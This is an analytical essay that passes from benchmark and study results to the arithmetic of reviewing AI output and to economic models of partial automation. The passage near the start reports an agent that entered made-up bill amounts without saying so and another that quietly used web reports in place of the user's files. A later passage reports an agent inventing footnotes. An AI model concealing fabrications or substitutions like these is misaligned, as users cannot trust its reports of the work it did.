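Work that employers often reject could still be worth having if it arrives quickly and costs almost nothing. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* compares people and AI agents on 16 tasks. The researchers hired three freelancers for each task and ran four agent set-ups, using models from 2024 and 2025. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. On tasks both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agent set-ups with known costs.

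Some of the failures would be hard for an employer to notice. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the pictures, so it entered plausible made-up amounts without saying so. To catch this, someone has to compare the spreadsheet with the bills, which is most of the original job. In another task, an agent had trouble reading the company reports that the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead.

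The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of them used AI. Those who used it for individual steps finished 24.3% faster than people who worked without it, while those who handed it the whole task took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and debug its work. The second result comes from only about three people, because about 12 of the 48 freelancers used AI and three quarters of those used it only for individual steps. The researchers also suspect that the whole task was more often handed over by people with less expertise, who might have been slower anyway.

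METR found a similar slowdown in a better-known randomised trial from 2025, in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models at the time could already pass 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The 18 tasks in METR's 2025 grading comparison came from the same trial, and their results offer a partial explanation for the slowdown. The AI often wrote code that worked, but someone still had to clean it up and add tests and documentation.

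The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the way developers use them have changed. METR has since run a follow-up, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses why METR is redesigning the experiment. One reason is that developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task takes. Suppose a developer needs 40 minutes per task by hand, or two hours for three tasks. Three agents working in parallel finish all three in one hour. Each task then takes 60 minutes instead of 40, which looks like a slowdown, even though the developer finishes the work in half the time.

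### How much time does review leave?

Whether AI saves time depends on how often its work is acceptable and how long it takes to find out. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand. An employee gives it to an AI, spends r hours writing the request and checking the result, and uses the result with probability p. If it isn't good enough, they do the task themselves from the beginning. Then

expected time = r + (1 − p) × T

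A task in GDPval takes about seven hours on average. If an employee spends one hour checking the AI's work, accepts it 65% of the time and otherwise does the task themselves, they spend an average of 1 + 0.35 × 7 = 3.45 hours per task, saving about half the time.

The figure to use in this formula is the acceptance rate, which was zero, rather than Epoch AI's 65%, which is a rubric score. If the employee had to redo everything, the expected time would be eight hours, one hour more than without AI.

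Usually the work wouldn't need to be redone from scratch. If the AI's version is worth keeping, the time needed to repair it replaces T in the formula. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier criteria, so repairing a report that meets 65% of the criteria could take more than 35% of the original time.

| What happens to the output | Expected hours |
|---|---|
| Employer accepts 65% and redoes the rest | 3.45 |
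| Employer accepts none, repairs take 35% of the original time | 3.45 |
| Employer accepts none, repairs take 70% of the original time | 5.9 |
| Employer accepts none and redoes everything | 8 |

The first two rows have the same average, but in the first, the employee is usually finished after an hour and occasionally loses a whole day. In the second, every task takes about half a day and still requires someone who could have done it alone.

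If a person has to redo rejected work, AI saves time only when the acceptance rate is greater than the time spent checking the work divided by the time a person takes to do the task (p > r ÷ T). For a seven-hour task that takes one hour to check, the acceptance rate must exceed about 14%. GDPval's reviewers took about 27% as long to assess the work as it takes to do, so at their pace the acceptance rate would have to exceed about 27%.

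METR's maintainer review falls between these two figures. Maintainers would have merged about 40% of the patches that passed the tests, and 23% of all attempts. The 23% rate is the relevant one for a new problem, because its tests don't exist yet. If the maintainers had to rewrite every rejected patch, models from that period would have saved them time only where checking a patch took less than 23% of the time needed to write the fix.

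AI work that isn't acceptable as delivered can still save time if someone repairs it. In METR's 2025 comparison, none of the AI's patches was ready to merge, but METR estimated that fixing one took 42 minutes on average, compared with 78 minutes for writing it by hand. Using the AI therefore saves time only if giving it instructions and understanding what it did take less than 36 minutes. Someone who knows the project well could easily do both in that time, but a newcomer might need the full 36 minutes just to read the patch.

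The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every bad output. Suppose they miss one in ten, as might happen with invented figures in a tidy spreadsheet. In the example with a 65% acceptance rate, 3.5% of all tasks would then go out with a serious fault. If each of these takes 40 hours to fix, the expected time rises from 3.45 to about 4.6 hours. In a tax office or a hospital, the faults might also do harm more serious than the lost time.

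The model's fee matters little by comparison. In the workflow study, even the more expensive of the two set-ups cost less than a tenth as much as a freelancer. Cheaper models would save employers little if people still had to spend an hour reading each result.

### Why acceptance could rise

Employers send back human work too. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of human patches, all of which their own projects had once merged. If a manager checks everyone's work, it is unfair to count checking time only for AI. Suppose a task takes an employee seven hours and the manager one hour to review, for a total of eight hours without AI. If the manager checks the AI's attempt first and gives the task to the employee only when it fails, the expected time at an acceptance rate of 65% is 1 + 0.35 × 8 = 3.8 hours. AI then saves 4.2 hours, compared with 3.55 if only the AI's work is counted as needing review.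 For most of these comparisons, we also don't know how often a human's first attempt would have been acceptable.

Better set-ups could help as well. A sentence in the instructions might have prevented many of the faults in METR's 2025 comparison, such as missing documentation. Feedback after the first attempt should help further, and METR and Epoch AI gave none in their tests. The workflow study includes two small examples. The agent Manus failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. Once a person had collected them, it did the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person working alone. An agent also filled in the spreadsheet correctly when given a description of how humans had read the bills. In both cases, someone first had to work out what was going wrong, which is worth the effort for a weekly task but perhaps not for a yearly one.

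Hong and colleagues also expect acceptance of a task to change quickly once AI reaches the required quality. The arithmetic behind full-pass rates on Agents' Last Exam supports this, as the table shows for a piece of work with 20 independent requirements.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A rise in the average score from 65% to 90% would make little difference to an employer who needs work that is ready to use. A rise from 90% to 99% would let that employer accept most of the work. In practice, the change would be less sudden than in the table, because faults tend to occur together. A model that misunderstands the request will miss several requirements at once. An employer may also overlook a minor fault.

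Of the tasks Epoch AI tested, only the basic chart has clearly crossed this threshold so far. Across many tasks, acceptance should rise more gradually, because each task crosses at a different time. The Remote Labor Index fits this pattern. Its best automation rate rose from 2.5% to about 4% and then to 15.8%. A freelancer who makes one kind of product animation might notice almost no change during that rise, then lose most of that work within a few months.

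## Does skill at tested tasks predict skill at untested ones?

If AI skill at one kind of work predicts skill at others, the five hours of the accountant's 40-hour week that the tests capture are a good sample of the rest, and it matters little that the captured share is small. If developers have to build skill at each kind of work separately, results on tax returns don't predict how well AI can interview staff, and its ability to do the other 35 hours of work is unknown.

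The evidence so far suggests that skill at written, self-contained tasks carries over well from one subject to another, but much less predictably to work in a different form, such as operating a computer by sight or improving with practice.

### One score from many benchmarks

The main statistical argument for a general skill comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken every test, and 40% on a hard test can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the solution, which resembles a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale:

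expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

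Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, since none of them are known in advance. The benchmarks can be put on one scale because some models were tested on several of them. Epoch AI fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

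Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, as they must for a single number to summarise them. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs, ranking the models that had taken both tests and correlating the two rankings. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts how models will rank in maths almost as well as how they will rank on another coding test.

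Much of this agreement may reflect release dates, just as children's height and arithmetic skill rise together because both increase with age. The models in one of the data sets range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer one higher. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test.

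A forecaster also needs to know how well a model does the untested work, but correlations only show whether models rank similarly on different tasks. The best model at both preparing tax returns and interviewing staff could still succeed at 90% of the returns and 10% of the interviews.

### General ability or broad training

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything that improves a model improves it on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of these abilities for every release.

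Skill at one task has sometimes carried over to others, but not always. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. But early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

To look for separate abilities, Epoch AI found the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This first combination had positive weights on all the benchmarks and captured about half the variation. The second separated models that were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and several OpenAI models were at the other.

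Anthropic had focused on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, but the second combination was only borderline significant. Many models also had no scores on many of the tests. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar ones, which could make models look more alike than they are. The number of abilities found also varies by study. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one that year.

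The two explanations lead to different predictions about untested work. If there is one general ability, a model that gains ten points on the index should get better at reconciling accounts and at interviewing staff, even if no developer has thought about either task. If abilities are separate, the model will get better at reconciling accounts when a developer buys accounting data, and at interviewing when somebody builds an exercise for it. Untested work would then lag behind, because developers can train more easily on work they can grade.

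Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores alone can hardly show whether a company's models have a general ability or the company had enough money to train them on everything, because both would produce much the same scores. Better evidence has to come from work that no benchmark covers.

### What workers thought of 60,000 answers

The broadest such evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech. The paper tested models on 6,648 O*NET tasks, which is more than a third of the full list and about seven times as many as Mercor found its 29 agent benchmarks covered.

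The researchers first kept only the tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote six examples of each task, about 150 words each, and checked that each example contained all the information needed for a solution. For each example used in the survey, five language models wrote answers of no more than 700 words. These models came from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025.

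The raters were people in the US with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that each example was realistic and representative, rated its five answers without knowing that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. After discarding and replacing about 43% of the initial data for quality reasons, the researchers had 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples.

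Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 means that most of the work needs redoing, 4 to 6 that the answer is useful after edits, 7 that it is just good enough to use as is, 8 that it matches an average worker's, and 9 that it is better than that. The models scored at least 7 in 60% of cases, at least 8 in 49.7%, and 9 in 27%. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' rate of scoring at least 7 rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

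Success varied less between job families than one might expect. The table's last column shows how far success would fall from 60% on a task ten times as long.

| Job family | Usable as is | Average human time | Drop for a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | None detectable |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours | None detectable |
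| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | None detectable |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | About 3.5 points |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | About 7 points |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | About 4 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | About 7 points |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | None detectable |

Computing has by far the most benchmarks, yet its success rate is near the bottom. If models were good only at work that resembles public tests, that rate should be near the top. It is low partly because the computing tasks are longer. The overall relation between length and success would account for roughly 8 points of the 12-point gap between computing and healthcare support. Raters in different occupations may also have different standards, and for repair work the study includes only the part that a model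 can do in writing. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is skilled at written work in only a few heavily tested fields. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most job families.

This doesn't show that the skill comes from one general ability. A model could have learned about boiler repair from manuals and about nursing from textbooks. But a forecaster could still use skill at tested written tasks to predict skill at untested ones, as long as developers keep training on such a wide range of text.

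### What the 60% leaves out

The 60% applies only to tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model would help with, so it isn't a share of all work. Mertens and colleagues say so, and add that they measured what AI can do, not what employers use it for.

The written format removes much of what makes untested work hard. An interview with an employee about a suspicious payment might become a 150-word description of the situation and a request for a list of questions to ask. The model doesn't have to notice that the employee is avoiding a question. It also doesn't have to find documents, use software or respond to a client who changes their mind. The study covers a wide range of subjects, but presents them all in much the same self-contained form that benchmarks use.

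The ratings are also opinions. One rater decided each case by imagining how a manager would react to an answer that nobody was going to use. Raters may have missed errors that would appear only when someone relied on the answer. People responsible for the result, such as Epoch AI's staff and the maintainers in METR's review, have been much stricter.

The study's 700-word limit on answers is a further reason for caution. Its computing tasks take people 20 hours on average, and 700 words can hardly contain that much programming. Mertens and colleagues think the limit rarely mattered, because 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the models were told about the limit, so they may have outlined a solution where an employer would want the finished product.

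On the other hand, the newest of these models came out in August 2025, so current ones would probably get higher ratings.

### How METR measures time horizons

Task length matters surprisingly little in the MIT study. Its fitted curve predicts that 67% of answers are usable for a 15-minute task and 57% for a ten-hour one. METR's research on software found a much steeper decline. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

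Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR calculates it.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 ranged from picking out the right file from a list of four, which takes three seconds, to research projects that take a day or more.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. METR uses the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts, and estimates the time where it has no successful attempt.
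3. Let a model try each task about eight times, and count every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve to the results: chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))). Here t is the human time for the task, and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
5. Read off h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.
6. Plot the horizons of many models against their release dates.

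The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for o3 (2025), doubling roughly every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, but grew at about the same rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do half of everything that takes a person two hours, or that it can work alone for that long.

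The human times also come from people who are new to the project. In a small comparison on METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task rated at two hours might therefore take an experienced maintainer seven to 24 minutes. Models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those in a changing environment, although their performance on these improved at a similar rate.

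### Why one curve is flat and the other steep

METR's average slope is about 0.6 for each doubling of task length, which equals 2.0 for each tenfold increase. The MIT slope is 0.27 for each tenfold increase. When Mertens and colleagues re-analysed METR's data, they got 1.08, which is still four times as steep as their own MIT result. The table shows what METR's average slope implies for a model with a two-hour horizon, next to the fitted MIT curve for all 41 models.

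| Human time | METR's average slope, two-hour horizon | MIT curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 57% |
| 20 hours | 12% | 55% |

Both curves can be right because they describe different kinds of work. In much software work, each step depends on earlier ones, and one mistake can ruin the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A longer piece of written advice may require more reading without adding steps where one mistake ruins the result. If an accountant carries a wrong balance from January to December, the whole reconciliation fails, but a letter to a client can still be useful with one weak paragraph.

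METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that longer problems were much harder for models on a competitive programming benchmark, but that video length had little effect on how well models answered questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

The methods probably explain some of the difference too. METR scores its tasks automatically against a fixed standard, while a human rater can overlook a small fault. The MIT examples supply all the facts, so a model may skip the work that takes up most of a person's time. Raters also estimated durations from memory, and errors in those estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which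 seems unlikely.

The time horizon isn't useful when the curve is as flat as MIT's. The fitted MIT curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, which seems very long for a group that includes models from 2023. But it reaches 80% only for tasks of under three seconds, far shorter than any in the data. METR doesn't use horizons where the slope is below 0.25 per doubling for most models, and the MIT slope is about 0.08.

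Doubling times aren't comparable either. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. But their curve is so flat that success has to rise by only about two percentage points for the length to double, compared with about 15 points near the middle of METR's average curve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year, and they use it for a projection to 2030.

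For untested work, a long time horizon in software may therefore understate how well AI handles long written tasks whose steps are loosely connected, and overstate how well it handles shorter jobs in areas where models are weak.

### Similar growth, very different levels

Models are much weaker in some areas than in others. METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks in 2025 and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, maths contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Epoch AI gave the example in February 2026 that a five-hour horizon in software could mean only three minutes for this kind of computer use. When its researcher asked an agent to copy an article into a publishing program, the agent copied the main text but made up the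 footnotes.

But the horizon for computer use was growing about as fast as the one for software. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use would be about two years behind. The horizon for self-driving was growing much more slowly, doubling around every 20 months.

This gives some support for using the trend in software to forecast progress in other work, but not for assuming that models are already as capable there. For example, a model with a 20-hour software horizon might still fail at moving figures between three old programs, a task that might take an accountant two hours. A model released two years later might succeed.

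The evidence for this comparison is weak, however. For several benchmarks, METR had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. It had few areas with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether weak areas usually catch up. The data contain almost nothing on the main skills of managers or nurses. All the areas except self-driving come from benchmarks, and developers can easily train on tasks that are cheap to run and grade. METR expects real work to be harder for AI, but doesn't know whether performance on it lags by a fixed amount or improves more slowly.

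METR can no longer measure the best models' horizons precisely, even in software. The January 2026 version of its test has 228 tasks, of which 31 take at least eight hours, and METR timed people on only five of those 31. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. By February, METR described the expanded test as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. In May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

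The results also depend more on the analysis when there are few tasks left that models fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. We can therefore learn little about the models people use now from the best-known measure of how AI handles longer work.

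### Games nobody trained on and rare programming languages

Tasks that developers are unlikely to have trained on provide a more direct test of whether skill carries over. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and a model must find the single best move in each. Epoch AI keeps the game secret so that developers can't prepare for it. Models have still improved at the puzzles, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that their reasoning is already quite flexible.

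This is evidence against the strictest version of the contingent explanation, in which models learn only what developers teach them directly. But transfer between similar tasks could explain it. Developers may train on chess and many similar puzzles, and choosing a move from a written position is a short task with one right answer.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests longer tasks, in which a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its version failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks for the same job.

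The leaderboard uses each program twice, usually once in the popular language Go and once in Ada, which is much rarer in training data. Models do nearly as well in the rare languages as in the common ones. The models may have seen the original programs during training, but Epoch AI found that they rebuilt some programs they didn't appear to have memorised and failed to rebuild some they did appear to have memorised.

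*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* found that when strong agents work in a programming language they barely know, they write a program in a familiar language that generates the code. When the researchers banned this strategy, performance fell sharply. Written advice about the strategy didn't help weaker agents much, but ready-made helper code in Python improved some of them a lot.

An agent can do unfamiliar work by turning it into familiar work, such as coding. This should help with an accountant's unusual file format or an obscure tax form, since the agent can write a script and check the result. It would help less with an interview, because a script can't conduct one.

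### Learning with practice

People often start a job without the skills it needs and learn them within weeks. If AI could do the same, it would matter less whether a developer had trained it for a particular task. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this kind of learning by having a model repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card game. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours, and a player can achieve up to 21 objectives. Models can keep notes between games, and only the last few games count toward the score.

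Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same after many games as at the start. Their main mistake was taking too much "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day sooner. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with 3.5 for random play and about 0.6 for an expert. The models also rarely tried new decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. Even with an expert's strategy guide, they achieved only two to 3.5 more objectives.

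Epoch AI concluded that AI remained fairly limited by its training data. Within three months, newer models had partly overturned that conclusion. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that the best models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the top human player. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares a model given ten games with one given only two. By October, the extra practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 achieve five more objectives in one set-up, and other leading models two or three more.

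Some of the improvement came from GPT-6 Astra discovering how to use one card to avoid much of the game's difficulty, as the best human player had also done. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and the learning gains remain modest. The original test may also have understated what models could do. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI in July, criticised the way models had to take notes and compress their memory of earlier games.

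A game with a score is still much easier to learn from than most jobs. A model playing Earthborne Rangers gets feedback on its progress after every game, while a tax adviser who waits three years for an audit gets feedback once in that time.

### What to watch for

If AI has a general ability, new models' first scores on an unusual benchmark should be close to what their ECI predicts. If developers are training on one area at a time, first scores should fall well below the prediction and then rise after the benchmark becomes public. Epoch AI proposes a similar test but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which makes AI look less general than it is.

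Companies would have less reason to keep buying exercises for individual industries if they believed in a strong general ability. They now invest heavily in such data, which fits the contingent explanation better, although the exercises could also be improving general ability. A slowdown in investment would help distinguish the two explanations. Progress in areas with few customers, such as the work of court clerks, should stall first if abilities are separate, but continue along with coding if ability is general.

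Believers in general ability would also expect the gap between models' skill at software and at visual computer use to close without much special effort, and each generation of models to learn more from ten games of Earthborne Rangers. Sceptics would expect progress on computer use to depend on how much is invested in it, and learning to remain weak wherever feedback is slow or vague. For the accountant, the most informative experiment would be to give a new model a client's real accounts every month for a year, with no training on that client, and see whether December's reconciliation needs fewer corrections than January's.

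## How much does output rise if AI does only part of the work?

The work that AI can't do limits the value of its speed on everything else. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and AI makes a share s of it a times as fast. The faster part then takes s ÷ a, the rest still takes 1 − s, and

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ a)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The table gives the result for an AI ten times as fast as a person and for one that works instantly.

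| Share of working time that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 65% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Benchmarks capture 12.5% of the accountant's work, or five hours of a 40-hour week. If AI could do only those five hours, the accountant would get at most 14% more done, and a faster model would add almost nothing. If AI's skill carried over to everything except examining records and interviewing staff, it could do 28 of the 40 hours, and the accountant would get at most 3.3 times as much done.

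An error in s matters most when s is high. Estimating 65% instead of 60% raises the limit from 2.5 to 2.9, while estimating 95% instead of 90% doubles it from 10 to 20, because the work left for people halves. A forecaster who expects AI to do nearly everything therefore has to know quite precisely which work AI can't do, and often no benchmark covers that work.

The value of a has to account for the time people spend on instructions, checking and repairs. In the earlier example of a seven-hour task with a 65% acceptance rate, the employee spent an average of 3.45 hours per task, so a was only about 2, even if the model finished in minutes. With s at 60%, the total speed-up is then 1.4 instead of 2.2.

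A speed-up doesn't always raise output, either. If the accountant's clients have no more accounts to prepare, the firm does the same work in fewer hours. Output in the wider economy then rises only if the accountant uses the saved time for other work.

### Tasks that can't replace one another

For a whole economy, the gain also depends on how well plentiful work can replace scarce work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that the economy needs all of them and that a lot of one makes up poorly for a lack of another. In a simple version of their model, total output Y is

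Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1) ÷ σ))^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily tasks replace one another. When σ is below 1, output stays limited even with unlimited amounts of every task but one. An audit firm with free, instant calculations can't finish many more audits if it still conducts the same number of staff interviews.

Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, while the amount of everything else stays the same. The terms for those tasks drop out of the sum, and output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ)). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). With σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would therefore raise output by only about 2%.

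Conversable Economist also describes a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives the same 19% when σ is 0.2 and the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, output would more than double. The table shows how much the increase in output varies when AI does this half of the work for free.

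| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in output if freed workers do nothing else | Rise in output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 138% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 300% |

With fixed proportions and everybody moving to the remaining tasks, output doubles, as in the speed-up formula with s at 50%. The right-hand column is too optimistic for a whole economy, because the remaining tasks also need land, machines and manual skills that a former analyst can't supply. The left-hand column seems too pessimistic over more than a few years, since most people who lose their work eventually find other work. So a forecaster who knew exactly what share of work AI could do would still be very unsure about output.

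Economists who think that σ is low often point to computers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert. US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. This is good evidence about technologies that do some of the work, but weaker evidence about one that could do nearly all of it, because no earlier technology came close to doing that.

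The results of Jones and Tonetti's simulations depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. If AI continues the pattern of automation in the US private sector since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating and incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines do the last of the weak links. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the model stops being useful at about that point. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a method they call "heroic".

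Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor, one of the optimists, predicts in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, partly because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

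Bottlenecks also don't rule out a large one-off gain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) distinguishes a permanent rise in the growth rate from a single rise in the level of output. If AI cheaply automates all but a small fraction of tasks, it may do many orders of magnitude more of the automated work than people did, which would raise output a great deal even with severe bottlenecks. If the rise happens within a few years, growth during those years is explosive even if it later returns to normal.

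### When quality multiplies

The weak-link model is about how much of each task gets done, but in some work, how well people do each task matters more. The economist Michael Kremer called his 1993 theory of such work the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, the quality of the product is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time between the tasks that machines don't do.

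Suppose an audit consists of five tasks, and an auditor who does all of them has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The whole audit is then right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Now suppose AI takes over two tasks, and the auditor spends the freed time on the other three, which raises the chance of getting each one right to 95%.

| AI's chance of getting each of its two tasks right | Chance that the whole audit is right |
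|---|---|
| 70% | 42% |
| 83% | 59% |
| 90% | 69% |

If quality is all that counts, the firm should use the AI only if it gets more than 83% of its tasks right. The AI can do its two tasks worse than the auditor would and still improve the audit, because the auditor has more time for the rest. Below 83%, the firm gains nothing from using the AI, so a steady rise in the AI's quality can lead to a sudden decision to automate.

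Gans and Goldfarb add that firms may have to automate several tasks together or not at all, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that exposure indices, which add up ratings of how suitable each task is for AI, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Coverage figures that add up tasks one by one have the same weakness. In the audit, automating two of the five tasks doesn't mean the firm needs 40% fewer auditors.

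### Acemoglu's estimate, with other shares

Economists often use a simpler calculation to get from tasks to GDP. If AI affects a share s of the work and saves a fraction c of its cost, total costs fall by s × c. This is another form of the speed-up formula, with c equal to 1 − 1 ÷ a. When the savings are small, productivity rises by almost the same percentage as costs fall.

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known estimate in 2024. In the published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, AI raises total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* traces the estimate's figure for the share of work affected by AI to two earlier studies. One rated about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, and the other's results suggest that automating 23% of those exposed tasks would pay. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all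 tasks, so a 0.66% gain implies an average saving of about 14% on those tasks.

The calculation is easy to repeat with a larger share.

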